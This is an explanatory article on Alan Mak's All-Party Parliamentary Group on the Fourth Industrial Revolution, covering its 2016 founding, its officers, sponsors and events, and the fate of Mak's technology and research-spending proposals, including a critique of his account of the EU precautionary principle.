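# Alan Mak and the All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Fourth Industrial Revolution

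## What was the group, and why did Alan Mak found it?

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Fourth Industrial Revolution was a cross-party group of MPs and peers in the UK Parliament interested in artificial intelligence, robotics, automation and related technologies. Alan Mak, the Conservative MP for Havant in Hampshire, founded it in October 2016 and became its first chair. He took the name from Klaus Schwab, executive chairman of the World Economic Forum, which holds the yearly meeting of business and political leaders at Davos, Switzerland.

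An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal group of MPs and peers who share an interest in a policy area, region or country, and it has no official status within Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data and Emerging Technologies APPG* (2026), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary records. A group can hold meetings, invite ministers and companies to speak, and publish reports. It cannot summon witnesses, as a select committee can, or require the government to respond to what it publishes, and it has no part in passing laws. The all-party group on manufacturing, for instance, sent a written submission to a select committee's inquiry into productivity, as a trade association might. Mak already chaired one such group, the APPG for Entrepreneurship, whose members heard from David Gauke, Chief Secretary to the Treasury, in October 2016.

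The UK Parliament's *Register Of All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2018) lists groups on several hundred subjects, including the Fourth Industrial Revolution. By then, drones, data analytics, the future of work and artificial intelligence each had a separate group. The artificial intelligence group dates from January 2017, according to King's College London's *King's staff and students part of All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*.

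### Schwab's four revolutions

Schwab set out his idea in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in December 2015. New technologies, he wrote, were blurring the lines between the physical, digital and biological spheres, and he counted this as an industrial revolution in its own right, distinct from the computer age before it. Mak (2016), in *Masters of the Revolution*, a policy report published that November, drew on Schwab for a timeline:

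| Revolution | Period | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Late 1700s | Water and steam power mechanised production; railways and more reliable shipping widened trade |
| Second | Late 1800s | Electricity brought mass production, and wired and wireless communication |
| Third | 1970s | Electronics and computing automated production further and led to the internet |
| Fourth | 2000s onwards | "Cyber-physical systems" join digital technology and AI to machines and to people |

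This joining-up is supposed to set the fourth industrial revolution apart from the third. Mak gave MPs the examples of a boiler that detects its own fault, calls an engineer and orders the spare part, and a factory that runs around the clock on only raw materials and energy.

The distinction between the third and fourth revolutions is the weak point in the scheme, because both rest on computing and only about thirty years separate them, compared with roughly a century between the first and the second. Even MPs who were keen on the technology disagreed about the numbering. James Heappey, a Conservative, followed the writer Jeremy Rifkin in thinking that this was the third revolution. His colleague Chris White preferred the manufacturers' term, "Industry 4.0", and said that "we all call it different things".

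The phrase still spread quickly. The Forum made it the theme of its January 2016 meeting at Davos, and the bank UBS wrote a white paper on it for the meeting. In *Britain can lead the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Mak credited that meeting with bringing the subject into the mainstream. The Chancellor, Philip Hammond, used the phrase in his October speech to the Conservative Party conference, ten months after Schwab's article.

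### The Commons debate of September 2016

Mak, a former City solicitor and business owner, had won Havant in May 2015, succeeding David Willetts. Willetts was the minister behind the "Eight Great Technologies", a policy of the 2010–2015 Coalition Government that put public money into eight fields where ministers thought Britain could lead, including robotics, big data, synthetic biology and energy storage. He later became one of the group's officers, by then as a member of the House of Lords.

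Mak's campaign in Parliament started with a debate. On 3 May 2016 he asked the Backbench Business Committee, which allots Commons time to subjects that backbenchers propose, for three hours in the main Chamber. Peter Kyle, the Labour MP for Hove, was a joint applicant. The committee's *Transcript of meeting* (2016) shows that members were slightly bemused. Jess Phillips, a Labour member, had not known that there had been a second or third industrial revolution, and Philip Hollobone, a Conservative, asked what they were. Phillips also called the draft motion "sycophantic", because Mak was only asking ministers to carry on with what they were doing.

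Mak replied that the concept was too new and too broad for him to ask for any one intervention. He then listed some of the subjects it covered, including nanotechnology, personalised medicine, computer games, artificial intelligence, apprenticeships and renewable energy. This answer concedes a good deal to Phillips, because a minister can agree to a motion on all of these subjects without agreeing to do anything.

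The motion debated on 8 September still contained the wording that Phillips disliked. According to the transcript reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2016), MPs were to acknowledge that the UK was in a strong position to take advantage of the Fourth Industrial Revolution (4IR), welcome the World Economic Forum's view that fusing the technologies could promote growth, note the contribution of small and medium-sized businesses, and call on the Government "to continue introducing and supporting policies" that kept the country at the forefront.

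Mak told the House he believed this was the first time the Chamber had debated the topic. The claim is his own, so the qualification is worth keeping, but he omitted it from his PoliticsHome article of the same day and from his November report, where he called the debate the "first ever".

His argument ran as follows. Britain was in a "global race", and the countries best placed to win it had free markets, low taxes and competitive regulation. An early start would give Britain a comparative advantage, as steam had 250 years before, so the Government should prepare for disruptive technologies and not wait to react to them. He accepted that machines would displace some workers, especially in low-skill and low-wage jobs, but he expected the unemployment to be short-term and wanted welfare, education and training policy to bridge the gap. He made three requests, which Hansard (2016), the official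 record, gives in full:

- regional investment funds for 4IR technologies, so that the gains would not gather in London and the south-east;
- government purchasing that favoured British 4IR products;
- continued investment in digital infrastructure, including a new phase of fibre broadband and 5G mobile internet.

Kyle seconded the motion but was more concerned with the speed of the change. He said earlier revolutions had taken centuries, while this one would spread through the economy in years, faster than schools and employers could train people for it. He thought the Government was rolling out its apprenticeship levy too quickly. Training that started after 16 came too late for technology firms, he argued, and making them pay for it through the levy might lead them to put less money into schools. He quoted the former Conservative education secretary Lord Baker, who had compared the Government's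 favoured list of GCSE subjects with the curriculum of 1904 and found them almost identical. Kyle also asked ministers to include materials industries such as steel and ceramics in the "catapults", the state-backed centres that help firms turn research into products.

Jesse Norman, a junior minister at the new Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, gave a reply that was odder than Mak's later accounts of it suggest. Norman said he was "quite sceptical" about the language of the motion. Borrowing Voltaire's joke about the Holy Roman Empire, he worried that the fourth industrial revolution was neither the fourth, nor particularly industrial, nor a revolution. He thought bigger markets, better materials and the human appetite for risk drove change now, as they always had. He considered Willetts's list of eight technologies a better guide than "talking airily in terms of revolutions".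 He also took seriously the economist Robert Gordon's argument that the great century of innovation ended in about 1970, though he did not share Gordon's pessimism.

Norman then described what the Government was already doing, chiefly through the catapults, and said it wanted to lead this revolution, "whether it be the third or the fourth". He did not commit to any of Mak's three requests.

Norman, the minister, also spoke halfway through the debate. Seven of the fourteen speakers followed him, including most of those who voiced worries. Ronnie Cowan of the Scottish National Party had already described Inverclyde, where male unemployment reached 26% in 1986 after the shipyards collapsed, as a warning about innovation without a social conscience. After Norman's speech, the Conservative Kevin Hollinrake worried that companies like Uber and Amazon would take over whole supply chains and leave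 no room for small businesses. Labour's Justin Madders feared for professional jobs as well as manual ones. Stephen Kinnock, a Labour MP who had worked at the World Economic Forum from 2009 to 2012, read out Schwab's own warning that the revolution might "robotize" humanity. The minister did not answer any of them on these points. The House then agreed to the motion without a vote.

Five days later, in a Huffington Post column titled *Why Britain Can Lead The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016), Mak described the outcome as a "bold commitment" by the Government. That is a generous reading of Norman's speech. The more solid result was that Mak gained allies in Kyle, Kinnock and Hollinrake, who all became officers of the group.

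### Mak's reasons

Nearly everything known about why Mak founded the group comes from Mak himself. His reasons are fairly consistent, but he gave them at different times, and the order is some evidence of which came first.

Schwab's influence came first. In his November report, Mak wrote that Schwab had "inspired" him to lead the Commons debate that led to the report. He did not credit Schwab with the group, which he said he founded because interest in the subject was growing in Parliament. The two men later wrote a joint article for The Times on a day when both were due to address the group. They described the group's purpose as connecting politicians with innovators, so that Westminster would tackle the legal, ethical and economic questions the technologies raised.

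Another of Mak's reasons was that MPs knew little about the subject. In *Britain must lead the fourth Industrial Revolution* (New Statesman, 2016), he wrote that the 4IR was still relatively unknown outside specialist circles and that the group would let MPs and peers "deepen their engagement" with industry figures and ministers. He said more bluntly in an interview before the launch, IBTimes UK's *Can robots and politics mix?*, that everyone in Parliament faced a learning curve, whatever their age. This is the only one of his reasons with some outside support. At a parliamentary event in November 2016, Nick Hurd, the industry minister, conceded that politicians, including ministers, had no in-depth understanding of the subject, according to *Parliamentary Panel Event on the Fourth Industrial Revolution and UK Manufacturing*, a report by GAMBICA, a trade body for the instrumentation and automation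 industry.

The Industrial Strategy, Theresa May's plan for productivity and growth, cannot have been an original motive, because she did not become Prime Minister until July 2016. In May 2016 Mak was focused on a national innovation plan that the Cameron government meant to publish that summer. He told the Backbench Business Committee that he wanted the 4IR "built in" to that plan and not bolted on, and in September he used the same phrase about the Industrial Strategy. He continued to press the point in October, when he spoke in the Commons *Industrial Strategy Debate* (2016) and welcomed the new Cabinet committee on the subject. The following March, in an Evening Standard column, *We need to nurture new tech for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017), he asked for "a smart state, not a big government" and presented the group as a way to give the 4IR the strongest possible political support.

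Brexit seems to be an argument that Mak added later still, when the project was already under way. He had backed Remain, and he applied for his debate seven weeks before the referendum. His speech of 8 September discussed the global race at length but did not mention leaving the European Union. The first page of the November report presents Brexit as a chance to drop what he called a risk-averse European culture that had stifled science. Brexit fitted his argument about the global race with little adjustment.

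GAMBICA's report instead attributes the initiative to the Free Enterprise Group, a group of free-market Conservative MPs. This looks like a confusion between the all-party group and Mak's report, which the Free Enterprise Group published. GAMBICA's writer was working from that report and the Free Enterprise Group's website in what he called "a quick background check". Two of the all-party group's six officers were Labour MPs. The mistake is easy to make, since Mak was promoting the report and the new group in the same weeks and in much the same language. He also did not present the group as a neutral forum. Its stated aim, on the page *All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Fourth Industrial Revolution* on his website, was to "support and promote" the revolution in Parliament.

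### When the group began, and who set it up

Mak founded the group in October 2016, give or take two weeks. In the report he published on 14 November, he wrote that he had founded it and signed himself as its chair. His New Statesman article of 31 October described him as launching the group "in the coming months", but he most likely meant the formal launch, which Hammond performed at the House of Commons on 20 March 2017. By then the group had had officers for about four months.

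All-party groups are set up by MPs and peers, but Liverpool City Region LEP, a local enterprise partnership that had a stand at the launch, wrote afterwards that this one had been "set up by government". The Chancellor's presence at the launch may explain the error, which is still in circulation. The trade magazine PWE came close to the same mistake when it took the launch as a sign of the government's desire to engage with the 4IR. Ministers themselves spoke of the group as other people's work. At the launch, according to Alan Mak's website, Hammond said he was delighted to "help you launch" it. Matt Hancock, then Minister for Digital, applauded its creation in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a speech to the group's autumn reception, as an example of Parliament doing its job of looking to the horizon.

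## Who ran and backed the group, and what did it do?

The group started with six officers. Mak was chair and Labour's Peter Kyle was vice-chair. The other four were the Conservatives Nigel Huddleston, Kevin Hollinrake and Lord Willetts, and Labour's Stephen Kinnock. Alan Mak's website listed all six, as did GAMBICA in December 2016 and the robot maker Shadow Robot in *Shadow invited to demo at launch of UK Parliament's APPG on 4IR* (2016). The Shadow Robot notice must date from 2017, because it announces the launch in March of that year.

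All five MPs had entered the Commons in May 2015, and none had yet been a minister. Willetts was the only officer who had run any part of government technology policy.

Wes Streeting, a Labour MP from the same 2015 intake, also helped Mak and Kyle establish the group, according to Mace Magazine's *Alan Mak*, a profile written in 2020 or later. He is not on any of the early lists, so he may have helped informally or become an officer later.

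### Companies and money

In his account of the launch, Alan Mak named eight companies supporting the group: Microsoft, HSBC, Lyceum Capital (a private equity firm), Boston Consulting Group, Sky Betting & Gaming, Deloitte, GE and Korn Ferry (a recruitment and consulting firm). He gave no sums and did not explain what the support consisted of. The list is slightly odd for a group whose founder talked so much about small businesses and a manufacturing revival, because it includes no start-ups and only one industrial manufacturer, GE.

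Groups have to declare their officers, their secretariat and any sizeable outside benefits in the Register of APPGs, so these details can be checked there. The group was on UK Parliament's list in July 2018, but it is not known who did its administrative work, what each of the eight companies gave, or whether the officers changed after the first year. The lack of figures doesn't mean that the companies gave nothing, since somebody paid for the group's receptions at Westminster.

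The sponsorship of single events is easier to trace. Oracle, the American software company, sponsored a panel on manufacturing in November 2016, and Microsoft sponsored one on digital skills the following year. Both companies sell cloud computing, and both had a speaker on the panel they sponsored. This is ordinary practice for all-party groups, but it means that MPs who came to learn about the technology heard about it partly from people whose companies had products to sell. GAMBICA's writer recorded that Oracle's speaker put in "a plug" for the company's cloud services.

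### The manufacturing panel of November 2016

This panel met on 22 November 2016 in the Jubilee Room at the Palace of Westminster. EEF, the manufacturers' organisation, arranged it and Mak chaired it, so it was only loosely the group's event. GAMBICA sent two people, and one of them, Sebastian Amos, wrote the report.

Vikram Kumar Singla of Oracle, one of four speakers, argued that customers now wanted outcomes rather than products, so they would pay for the miles a tyre covered instead of buying the tyre. Where people still wanted the product, he said, industry would have to tailor it to each buyer at mass-production prices.

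Chris Richards of EEF had been asking manufacturers what they thought of the 4IR. They expected gradual improvements in their products and supply chains to come first, and a more drastic change in their business models to come later. Richards added that technology was not enough without visionary leadership and a culture more willing to invest.

Kyle said the 4IR would need at least 30 years to come to fruition and called it an evolution. This was a calmer view than the one he had given the Commons in September, but it fits his main proposal, to promote industry to children in junior schools. He accepted that this would come too late for employers' current needs. He also wanted quality targets for the apprenticeship levy, and repeated his worry about its effect on under-16s.

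The minister, Nick Hurd, spoke in support of manufacturing, which he said employed 2.7 million people and had faster productivity growth than any other part of business. He expected the next ten years to change what people drive, how they travel and whether they drive themselves. Amos did not record him promising any new policy.

The discussion afterwards was mostly about education. People complained that schools had little or no data on what local companies needed, although many school leavers live and work within a few miles of where they grew up. Small firms found it hard to get into schools. Someone asked whether British banks were ready for riskier investments that took longer to produce returns. Amos declined to record in full one politician's questions about Egyptian cotton and about making sure that the 4IR did not leave out carers, saying the politician was "clearly in the wrong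 room". That seems harsh on the second question, which was reasonable at a meeting about technology and work.

Amos thought the brief was unclear. He found the session "very high level" and, although everything in it was relevant, it left "more questions than answers". He thought that without more detail it would be hard to focus the Government on what it should do for industry.

The criticism is fair, but it sets a high standard for a panel discussion. An all-party group can bring a minister together with the firms and trade bodies his policy affects, and this one did. Hurd heard manufacturers' complaints about schools and admitted to them how little ministers understood the subject. Amos saw no next step, however. Nothing obliged Hurd to answer the complaints, and Mak's first pamphlet had come out eight days before the panel, so it could not draw on anything said there.

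### Philip Hammond launches the group

The formal launch on 20 March 2017 was much grander. Mak put the audience at over 250 parliamentarians and business leaders, while Liverpool City Region LEP counted 150 guests. Some people may have left after the speeches, which could explain the gap, but Mak had more reason to round up, so the lower figure is safer. One guest, James Preen, owner of the firm Dream 3D, gave Hammond a 3D-printed portcullis, the emblem of Parliament.

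Hammond was a prominent speaker for such a new group to attract, since as Chancellor he controlled public spending. He spoke nine days before the Government gave formal notice that Britain was leaving the EU. He said the Government would embrace the technological revolution as the exit negotiations began, and would "actively manage its impact". He wanted to work with the group to make sure ministers were not missing "any of the twists and turns".

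PWE's *Launch of APPG on 4IR signifies major step forward* (2017) reports the more pointed part of the speech. Hammond attacked Britain's past failures to make money from its own inventions, which he blamed for its poor productivity and for its lagging behind its peers. He said the challenge was to supply the capital, talent, enterprise and regulation that would allow things invented in Britain to be "innovated, commercialised, and produced here". He also talked about physical infrastructure such as 5G, which the Treasury was working on.

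Hammond said that government could help, facilitate and in some cases kick-start, but that history showed it could not deliver lasting prosperity by itself. Mak had told IBTimes UK much the same before the launch: government should enable, fund early projects and champion British investment, but should not go back to picking companies as it had with the carmaker British Leyland in the 1970s. They agreed so closely that the launch was unlikely to challenge either man's views. PWE's reporter understood Hammond to have promised the Government's full support, but in his recorded remarks he expressed goodwill ("back you all the way") and announced no new money or policy.

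Mak told the audience that policy-makers in Westminster "have to respond" to an unprecedented wave of technology, and listed research, digital infrastructure and technical education as the places to invest. He said the group would raise awareness in Parliament and develop new policy proposals. Kyle was more guarded. He called the transformation of the economy unprecedented in scope and pace, though in November he had described a 30-year evolution. He said the transformation brought "serious challenges" as well as opportunities, and was most interested in its effect on work and employment.

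Liverpool City Region LEP used the evening to show LCR 4.0, a programme that helped small and medium-sized firms on Merseyside try out the new technologies. Its representative, Simon Reid, said that MPs and the Chancellor had taken an interest in the stand, and that people were surprised to find a region so far ahead. He hoped that "talk turns to action", and Amos had written something similar four months earlier.

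### Microsoft's panel on digital skills

The group's next recorded event was a panel on digital skills at the House of Commons. *'Bad for them and bad for the UK'*, a write-up by the sponsor, Microsoft, has no clear date, but it includes a photograph of Hammond at the launch, so Microsoft published it after 20 March 2017. It also dates a select committee report of June 2016 to "last year" and describes Louise Haigh as Labour's shadow minister for the digital economy, a job she left in the summer of 2017. Parliament dissolved on 3 May for a general election, so the likeliest date for the panel is March or April 2017.

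Mak, Haigh and Matt Hancock, the digital minister, sat on the panel with Hugh Milward of Microsoft and Anthony Painter of the RSA, a charity that researches social policy. They discussed the digital skills gap. Microsoft quoted an estimate that about 12.6 million British adults lacked basic digital skills, and the select committee had put the cost of the skills gap at £63 billion a year.

Haigh said failing to teach people these skills would be "bad for them and bad for the UK". Microsoft opens its article by attributing that opinion to the parliamentary group, but Haigh was a guest speaker, not one of its known officers. There is no sign that the group adopted a position on digital skills, or anything else, at this meeting.

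Hancock was more optimistic. He said the share of people who could not use the internet had fallen from 15% to 10% in ten years. But he was bothered that computer science had the highest graduate unemployment of any degree, which he called "absurd". He said courses that involved an employer did well and the rest had "terrible outcomes", so he wanted companies to help design and run training. He thought the Government would fall behind if it tried to do this alone. His view would have suited a technology company that had launched its own national training programme a few months earlier.

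Milward promised great benefits from the cloud, including personalised learning, precision medicine and predictive policing. But he said the path would "not always run smooth" and that Microsoft did not have all the answers. The panel agreed that technology had to become more affordable and accessible, and that privacy and security needed attention. Hancock went furthest on privacy and security, saying that society needed legislative rules as well as norms and ethics so that people would be comfortable with machine learning and with how others used their data.

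### Klaus Schwab comes to Westminster

On 16 October 2017 the group held its autumn reception, where Hancock and Schwab spoke. In a joint article in The Times that morning, Mak and Schwab called mastering the 4IR "the central economic, social and political question of our time".

Hancock came close to agreeing. He argued that these technologies differed in kind from earlier ones because investment in networks or AI has exponential effects, while the effects of older capital investment were additive. He thought the cause was a fall in the cost of storing and sending information, perhaps the fastest since the printing press, which he credited with bringing down "the whole feudal system of Government". He told the audience that change would probably never be this slow again in their lifetimes.

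He was still confident that people could shape the technology, because people had made it. Drawing on recent RSA research, he argued that the danger to jobs lay in failing to adopt new technology, and that the task was "redeployment not unemployment". He said machines should do the dangerous, boring and repetitive work and leave the creative and sociable work to humans. To support this, he offered coding lessons from the age of eight, free basic digital training for adults, and a partnership to coordinate what companies were already doing. He also praised a review of the British AI industry by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI entrepreneur Jérôme Pesenti, which the Government had published the day before.

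Unlike Hammond, Hancock made an announcement. The Government was opening a £25 million competition for projects to test 5G, including its uses in health and social care. This was the most concrete thing any minister said at the group's events, but the group can take little credit for it. The Chancellor had already announced the £740 million for full fibre and 5G in 2016, and ministers look for friendly audiences when they have a competition to open. The reception gave Hancock a room full of people who cared about 5G, with Schwab there to draw the press.

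### After 2017

Few events are on record after the Schwab reception. Mak had other commitments by then. The author's note in his second pamphlet on the subject, *Getting to the Future First* (Mak, 2017), described him in November 2017 as co-chairman of the all-party groups for apprenticeships and entrepreneurship. In 2019 he represented the 4IR group at the Munich Young Leaders meeting, part of the annual Munich Security Conference. But no public account of a panel, reception or report by the group between 2018 and 2020 has come to light, so it may have met without publicity or hardly at all.

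The group appears again in spring 2021, in one of two conflicting notices for what seems to be the same event. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, was planning a webinar on cyber security and Industry 4.0. Cyber Exchange's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Cyber Security* lists the 4IR group as techUK's partner and Mak as the group's chair. The digital infrastructure minister, Matt Warman, is to give the opening address and Mak is to run the panel. techUK's own page lists the APPG on New and Advanced Technologies as the partner, with its chair, Julian Knight, running the panel and Warman speaking last. Much of the remaining wording is identical, including a mention of the "super deductions" for business investment in the recent Budget, which Rishi Sunak had delivered on 3 March.

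Mak became a government whip on 21 April 2021, according to *Alan Mak*, his page on TheyWorkForYou, a website that tracks MPs' records. Whips make sure that their own side turns up and votes with the Government, which fits awkwardly with leading a cross-party campaign. The most natural reading is that Mak was going to chair the webinar, then became a whip, and Knight, a fellow Conservative, stepped in. The biography on Mak's website supports this reading, since it places his "leading roles in Parliamentary groups" before his appointment as a minister. If so, he chaired the group for about four and a half years. This is an inference, and it depends on the Cyber Exchange notice being the older of the two.

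It is less clear whether the group outlived his chairmanship. Knight's group could have been the 4IR group under a new name, or a separate body that happened to be available. The catalogue entry UK Parliament's *All Party Fourth Industrial Revolution Parlt Group* lists several versions of the old name but no successor. This is only slight evidence against a renaming, because a cataloguer could have opened a new entry for the renamed group. There is no firm date for the group's end.

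### The officers' later careers

The officers of 2016 went on to senior posts. Hollinrake became a business minister in 2022 and chairman of the Conservative Party in July 2025. Huddleston held several ministerial posts, the last at the Treasury, and was joint chairman of the party before Hollinrake. Willetts became chair of the UK Space Agency in 2022. After Labour won the general election of July 2024, Kinnock became minister for care under Streeting, the Health Secretary.

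Mak spent a little over a year as a whip and then two months as Exchequer Secretary, a junior Treasury post, in the summer of 2022. He returned to government in March 2024 as a junior minister at the Department for Business and Trade and the Cabinet Office. The official biography, *Alan Mak MP*, lists him there as a Parliamentary Under Secretary of State, while TheyWorkForYou lists him as a Minister of State, one rank higher. That job ended with the election, in which he held Havant by 92 votes.

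Kyle, the group's first vice-chair, became Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology in the new Labour government, with responsibility for AI policy. On 5 November 2024 the Conservatives appointed Mak, the group's founder, as his shadow. Mak left the front bench on 22 July 2025 to concentrate on his constituency, and Kyle moved to the Department for Business and Trade that September.

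## What policies did Mak propose as chairman, and what became of them?

Mak published his policies under his own name and through Conservative outlets, not through the group. His November 2016 report, *Masters of the Revolution*, was a Free Enterprise Group paper. His November 2017 pamphlet, *Getting to the Future First*, collected essays he had written for ConservativeHome, a news and comment site for Conservative activists. No report in the group's own name has come to light. Mak's web page about his work on the subject, *Technology and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, includes none, though the group had its own website and may have put shorter papers there. According to the page, Mak stepped down as chairman after he became a minister in 2021, and the group "no longer operates".

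Other all-party groups did publish findings. The one on artificial intelligence held seven evidence meetings in its first year, after which APPG AI (2017) recommended a Minister for AI in the Cabinet. The closest Mak's group came to a programme was *Britain has the talent to lead the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017), a column in The Times that he signed as chairman on the day the group launched. He asked for more research spending, a national institute for robotics and AI, and a regular review of skills, but he didn't claim that the other officers had agreed to any of it.

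The Free Enterprise Group did not endorse the 2016 report either. Under its standard disclaimer, which Mak reproduced on his website, each paper represents its author's own views, and help from the Institute of Economic Affairs does not imply endorsement. Mak had described the report in its text as "backed by" the Institute.

### The twenty recommendations of 2016

| Kind | What Mak recommended |
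| --- | --- |
| Money | Regional investment funds; a national "Catalyst Fund" for inventions that combine technologies; help for small firms to grow; fibre broadband and 5G |
| Research centres and advisory bodies | A vaccines centre; a robotics council; a robotics institute; national institutes for other 4IR technologies; regional test-beds; an AI commission |
| Regulation and security | A search for 4IR opportunities in Brexit; an end to reliance on the precautionary principle; flexible rules; stronger patents; a focus on cybersecurity |
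| Skills | Fast-track visas; lifelong learning; a review of the education system |
| Procurement and exports | Government buying of British 4IR products; promotion of British 4IR firms abroad |

Mak costed none of these proposals, and some are hard to disagree with, such as "a nation-wide focus on cybersecurity". The most specific was the vaccines centre, a new Catapult that would develop vaccines and guard against infectious disease. He wanted to fund it from the overseas aid budget because the vaccines would serve the wider world. He suggested building it at Porton Down in Wiltshire, which already had a defence laboratory, or on the South Coast, which had no Catapult and includes his constituency.

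The procurement proposal would also have required each department to publish a yearly account of how it had supported British innovation, including through its purchases. This is an odd fit for a free-market paper. Mak wrote that government should not be "picking winners", but he also wanted it to buy British and to fund institutes in fields he named. George Freeman, who chaired the Prime Minister's Policy Board, tried to answer this objection in his foreword by distinguishing a modern industrial strategy from the 1970s habit of subsidising failing companies. That distinction answers the charge of supporting failing companies, but it leaves open how ministers would know which new fields deserved an institute.

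Robotics posed another difficulty for Mak's first recommendation, which was to use Brexit to speed up Britain's lead. Under that recommendation, he reported a government estimate that 80% of British robotics research funding came from the EU. Britain would have to replace that money before Brexit could give the field any advantage, and Mak asked ministers to find a long-term source.

### Three proposals from a select committee

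Mak took three of his twenty proposals from the Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published a month before his own report, and acknowledged the source. They were the AI commission, the robotics institute and a Leadership Council for robotics and autonomous systems, which would bring together industry, academia and government to draw up a national strategy.

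A group of academics and industrialists had already proposed the Leadership Council in 2014. In March 2015 Greg Clark, then the minister for universities and science, accepted the idea in writing, saying "We will establish a Leadership Council", but the Government did not set it up. When the committee asked why, the Government replied that "things have moved on since then" and pointed to a meeting of senior officials and a lead official for robotics in the business department. The committee found government leadership "noticeably lacking" and asked for the council "without further delay".

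Clark, by then Business Secretary, was the guest speaker at the launch of Mak's report, where he said that its twenty recommendations "could not be better phrased". One of them repeated a promise that Clark himself had made and not kept. techUK (2016), whose warning against over-regulating AI Mak had quoted in the report, also wrote approvingly about the evening. Neither its account nor Mak's mentions Clark committing to carry out any particular recommendation.

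### What changed in 2017

The 2017 programme was shorter and easier to test. Mak now wanted Britain to spend 3% of GDP on research and development by 2030. By his figures, the country had spent £31.6 billion in 2015, or 1.68% of GDP, against an average of 2.4% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Reaching 3% in an economy of that size would have taken about £25 billion more a year. He wanted government spending on research and development to rise from 0.5% to 0.7% of GDP by 2027, which would have supplied less than £4 billion of that. Most of the increase therefore depended on companies, and he had few means of getting them to spend more. One was an Emerging Technologies Investment Fund, which would use public money already set aside to attract private investors. He cited a London fund that had used £14 million from City Hall to attract a further £64 million of private investment.

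He also replaced his 2016 proposal for several institutes with one for a single National Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, a cluster of companies and academics around a Catapult-style hub. A National Skills Review at the start of each Parliament would identify the skills that machines were replacing and check whether schools and training were keeping up. He modelled it on the government's regular reviews of defence and public spending. A British Innovation Principle would legally require every public body to assess how a policy or regulatory decision would affect innovation, alongside any risks from the technology.

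Mak's tone changed more than his policies did. Jeremy Corbyn's Labour Party had deprived the Conservatives of their majority in June 2017, and Mak now called the 4IR "a political imperative for the Conservative Party". He accused Labour of a "Luddite", union-led agenda of taxing robots and putting the future on hold. He saw the "banning" of Uber in London as a foretaste of Labour government, although Uber kept operating while it appealed against losing its licence. In the foreword, ConservativeHome's editor, Paul Goodman, praised the pamphlet for containing "no more party politics than is strictly necessary", but also warned of Britain's "first Marxist administration".

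All this was awkward for Mak as chairman of a group that had Labour's Peter Kyle as its vice-chair and that Mak's website had described at its launch as working "on a cross-party basis". The pamphlet carried a full advertisement for the group, with contact details. In the epilogue, Mak hoped the benefits of the 4IR would give people "a reason to vote Conservative". A few paragraphs later he invited readers to join the group as supporters or industry sponsors, which might reasonably have left a company unsure whether it was sponsoring the group's work or the Conservative cause.

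The parties agreed on a target for research spending. Mak acknowledged that Labour had promised the same 3% by 2030 at the June election. He had suggested around 3% in his Times column in March, before Labour's manifesto, but without a date. He said the difference was that Conservatives would make clear that the private sector had to do its part.

### Was he right about the precautionary principle?

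In 2016 Mak wanted Britain to "leave behind" the precautionary principle, the rule in EU law that lets regulators restrict a product while the science on its harm is uncertain. He summed it up as "if in doubt, don't innovate". A year later he proposed keeping it and adding the innovation principle alongside it, so that nobody would think Britain was abandoning health and safety. The case for this new duty relied on the claim that the old rule did not require regulators to weigh a technology's risks against its benefits to society.

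This is wrong as a statement of EU law. Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), regulators had to compare the likely short- and long-term consequences of acting and not acting, and include an economic cost-benefit analysis where appropriate and feasible. Measures also had to be proportionate and open to review as the science improved, and they could not aim at zero risk. The Treaty article that contained the principle also required the Community to take account of "the potential benefits and costs of action or lack of action". The Lisbon Treaty, which Mak cited as the principle's legal basis, kept those words.

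The EU's General Court enforced the requirement six months after his pamphlet. In 2013 the Commission had restricted fipronil, a pesticide made by BASF, to protect bees. The court annulled most of those measures because the Commission had imposed them without an impact assessment, according to the press release *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018). It upheld the limits on three other insecticides. The court held that the Commission had "breached the precautionary principle" by skipping the assessment, as quoted in the trade magazine New Food. But the restrictions had stood for nearly five years by then, so the ruling offers inventors little reassurance.

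Mak has a better case if the complaint is about practice. The communication could not change the law, but its guidance to regulators was to give public health more weight than economic considerations. For medicines, pesticides and food additives, companies had to prove their products were safe before selling them. For other products, regulators could shift the burden of proof to the producer only case by case, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone (2002) called the approach "deeply ambiguous" and noted that the Treaty never defined it.

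Genetically modified crops are his best example. BASF and Monsanto had withdrawn crop research from Europe, and Mak blamed EU hostility to the technology. MPs had reached a similar view of the rules in February 2015, 21 months before his report and before the Brexit referendum. The Science and Technology Committee's *EU regulation on GM Organisms not 'fit for purpose'* (2015) called for a system that judged a crop by its traits. According to the magazine The Biologist, the committee objected to the assumption that GM crops were inherently riskier than others, among other things. In this case, rules built on precaution did seem to count the risks of a technology more carefully than its benefits.

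GM crops, the chemical in babies' bottles and the drug trials that Mak cited all concern biology or chemistry. The Commission confined the principle to dangers to the environment and to human, animal or plant health. Mak gave no example of the principle holding back robots, 3D printers or AI software, the technologies he mostly wrote about. An innovation duty might still have helped the makers of these technologies, since it would have covered every public body and every kind of decision, but it would have corrected a different problem from the one he described.

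### What happened to the proposals

The Government later did several things that resembled Mak's proposals, but there is little evidence that it did them because of him. He had access to ministers and officials. In his 2017 epilogue he thanked Hammond, Clark and their officials for time spent "discussing and formulating policy ideas". Goodman, who was sympathetic to Mak, thought ministers had opened the door to him "just a bit".

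The Industrial Strategy white paper of November 2017 set a target of spending 2.4% of GDP on research by 2027, which Mak welcomed as meeting the OECD average. The target came from that June's Conservative manifesto, which also set a longer-term goal of 3%. In 2022 the Office for National Statistics found that it had been undercounting research by small firms, and its new figures put Britain above 2.4% without any extra research. Mak's figure of 1.68% for 2015 was probably too low for the same reason, which would mean Britain was not as far behind as he thought.

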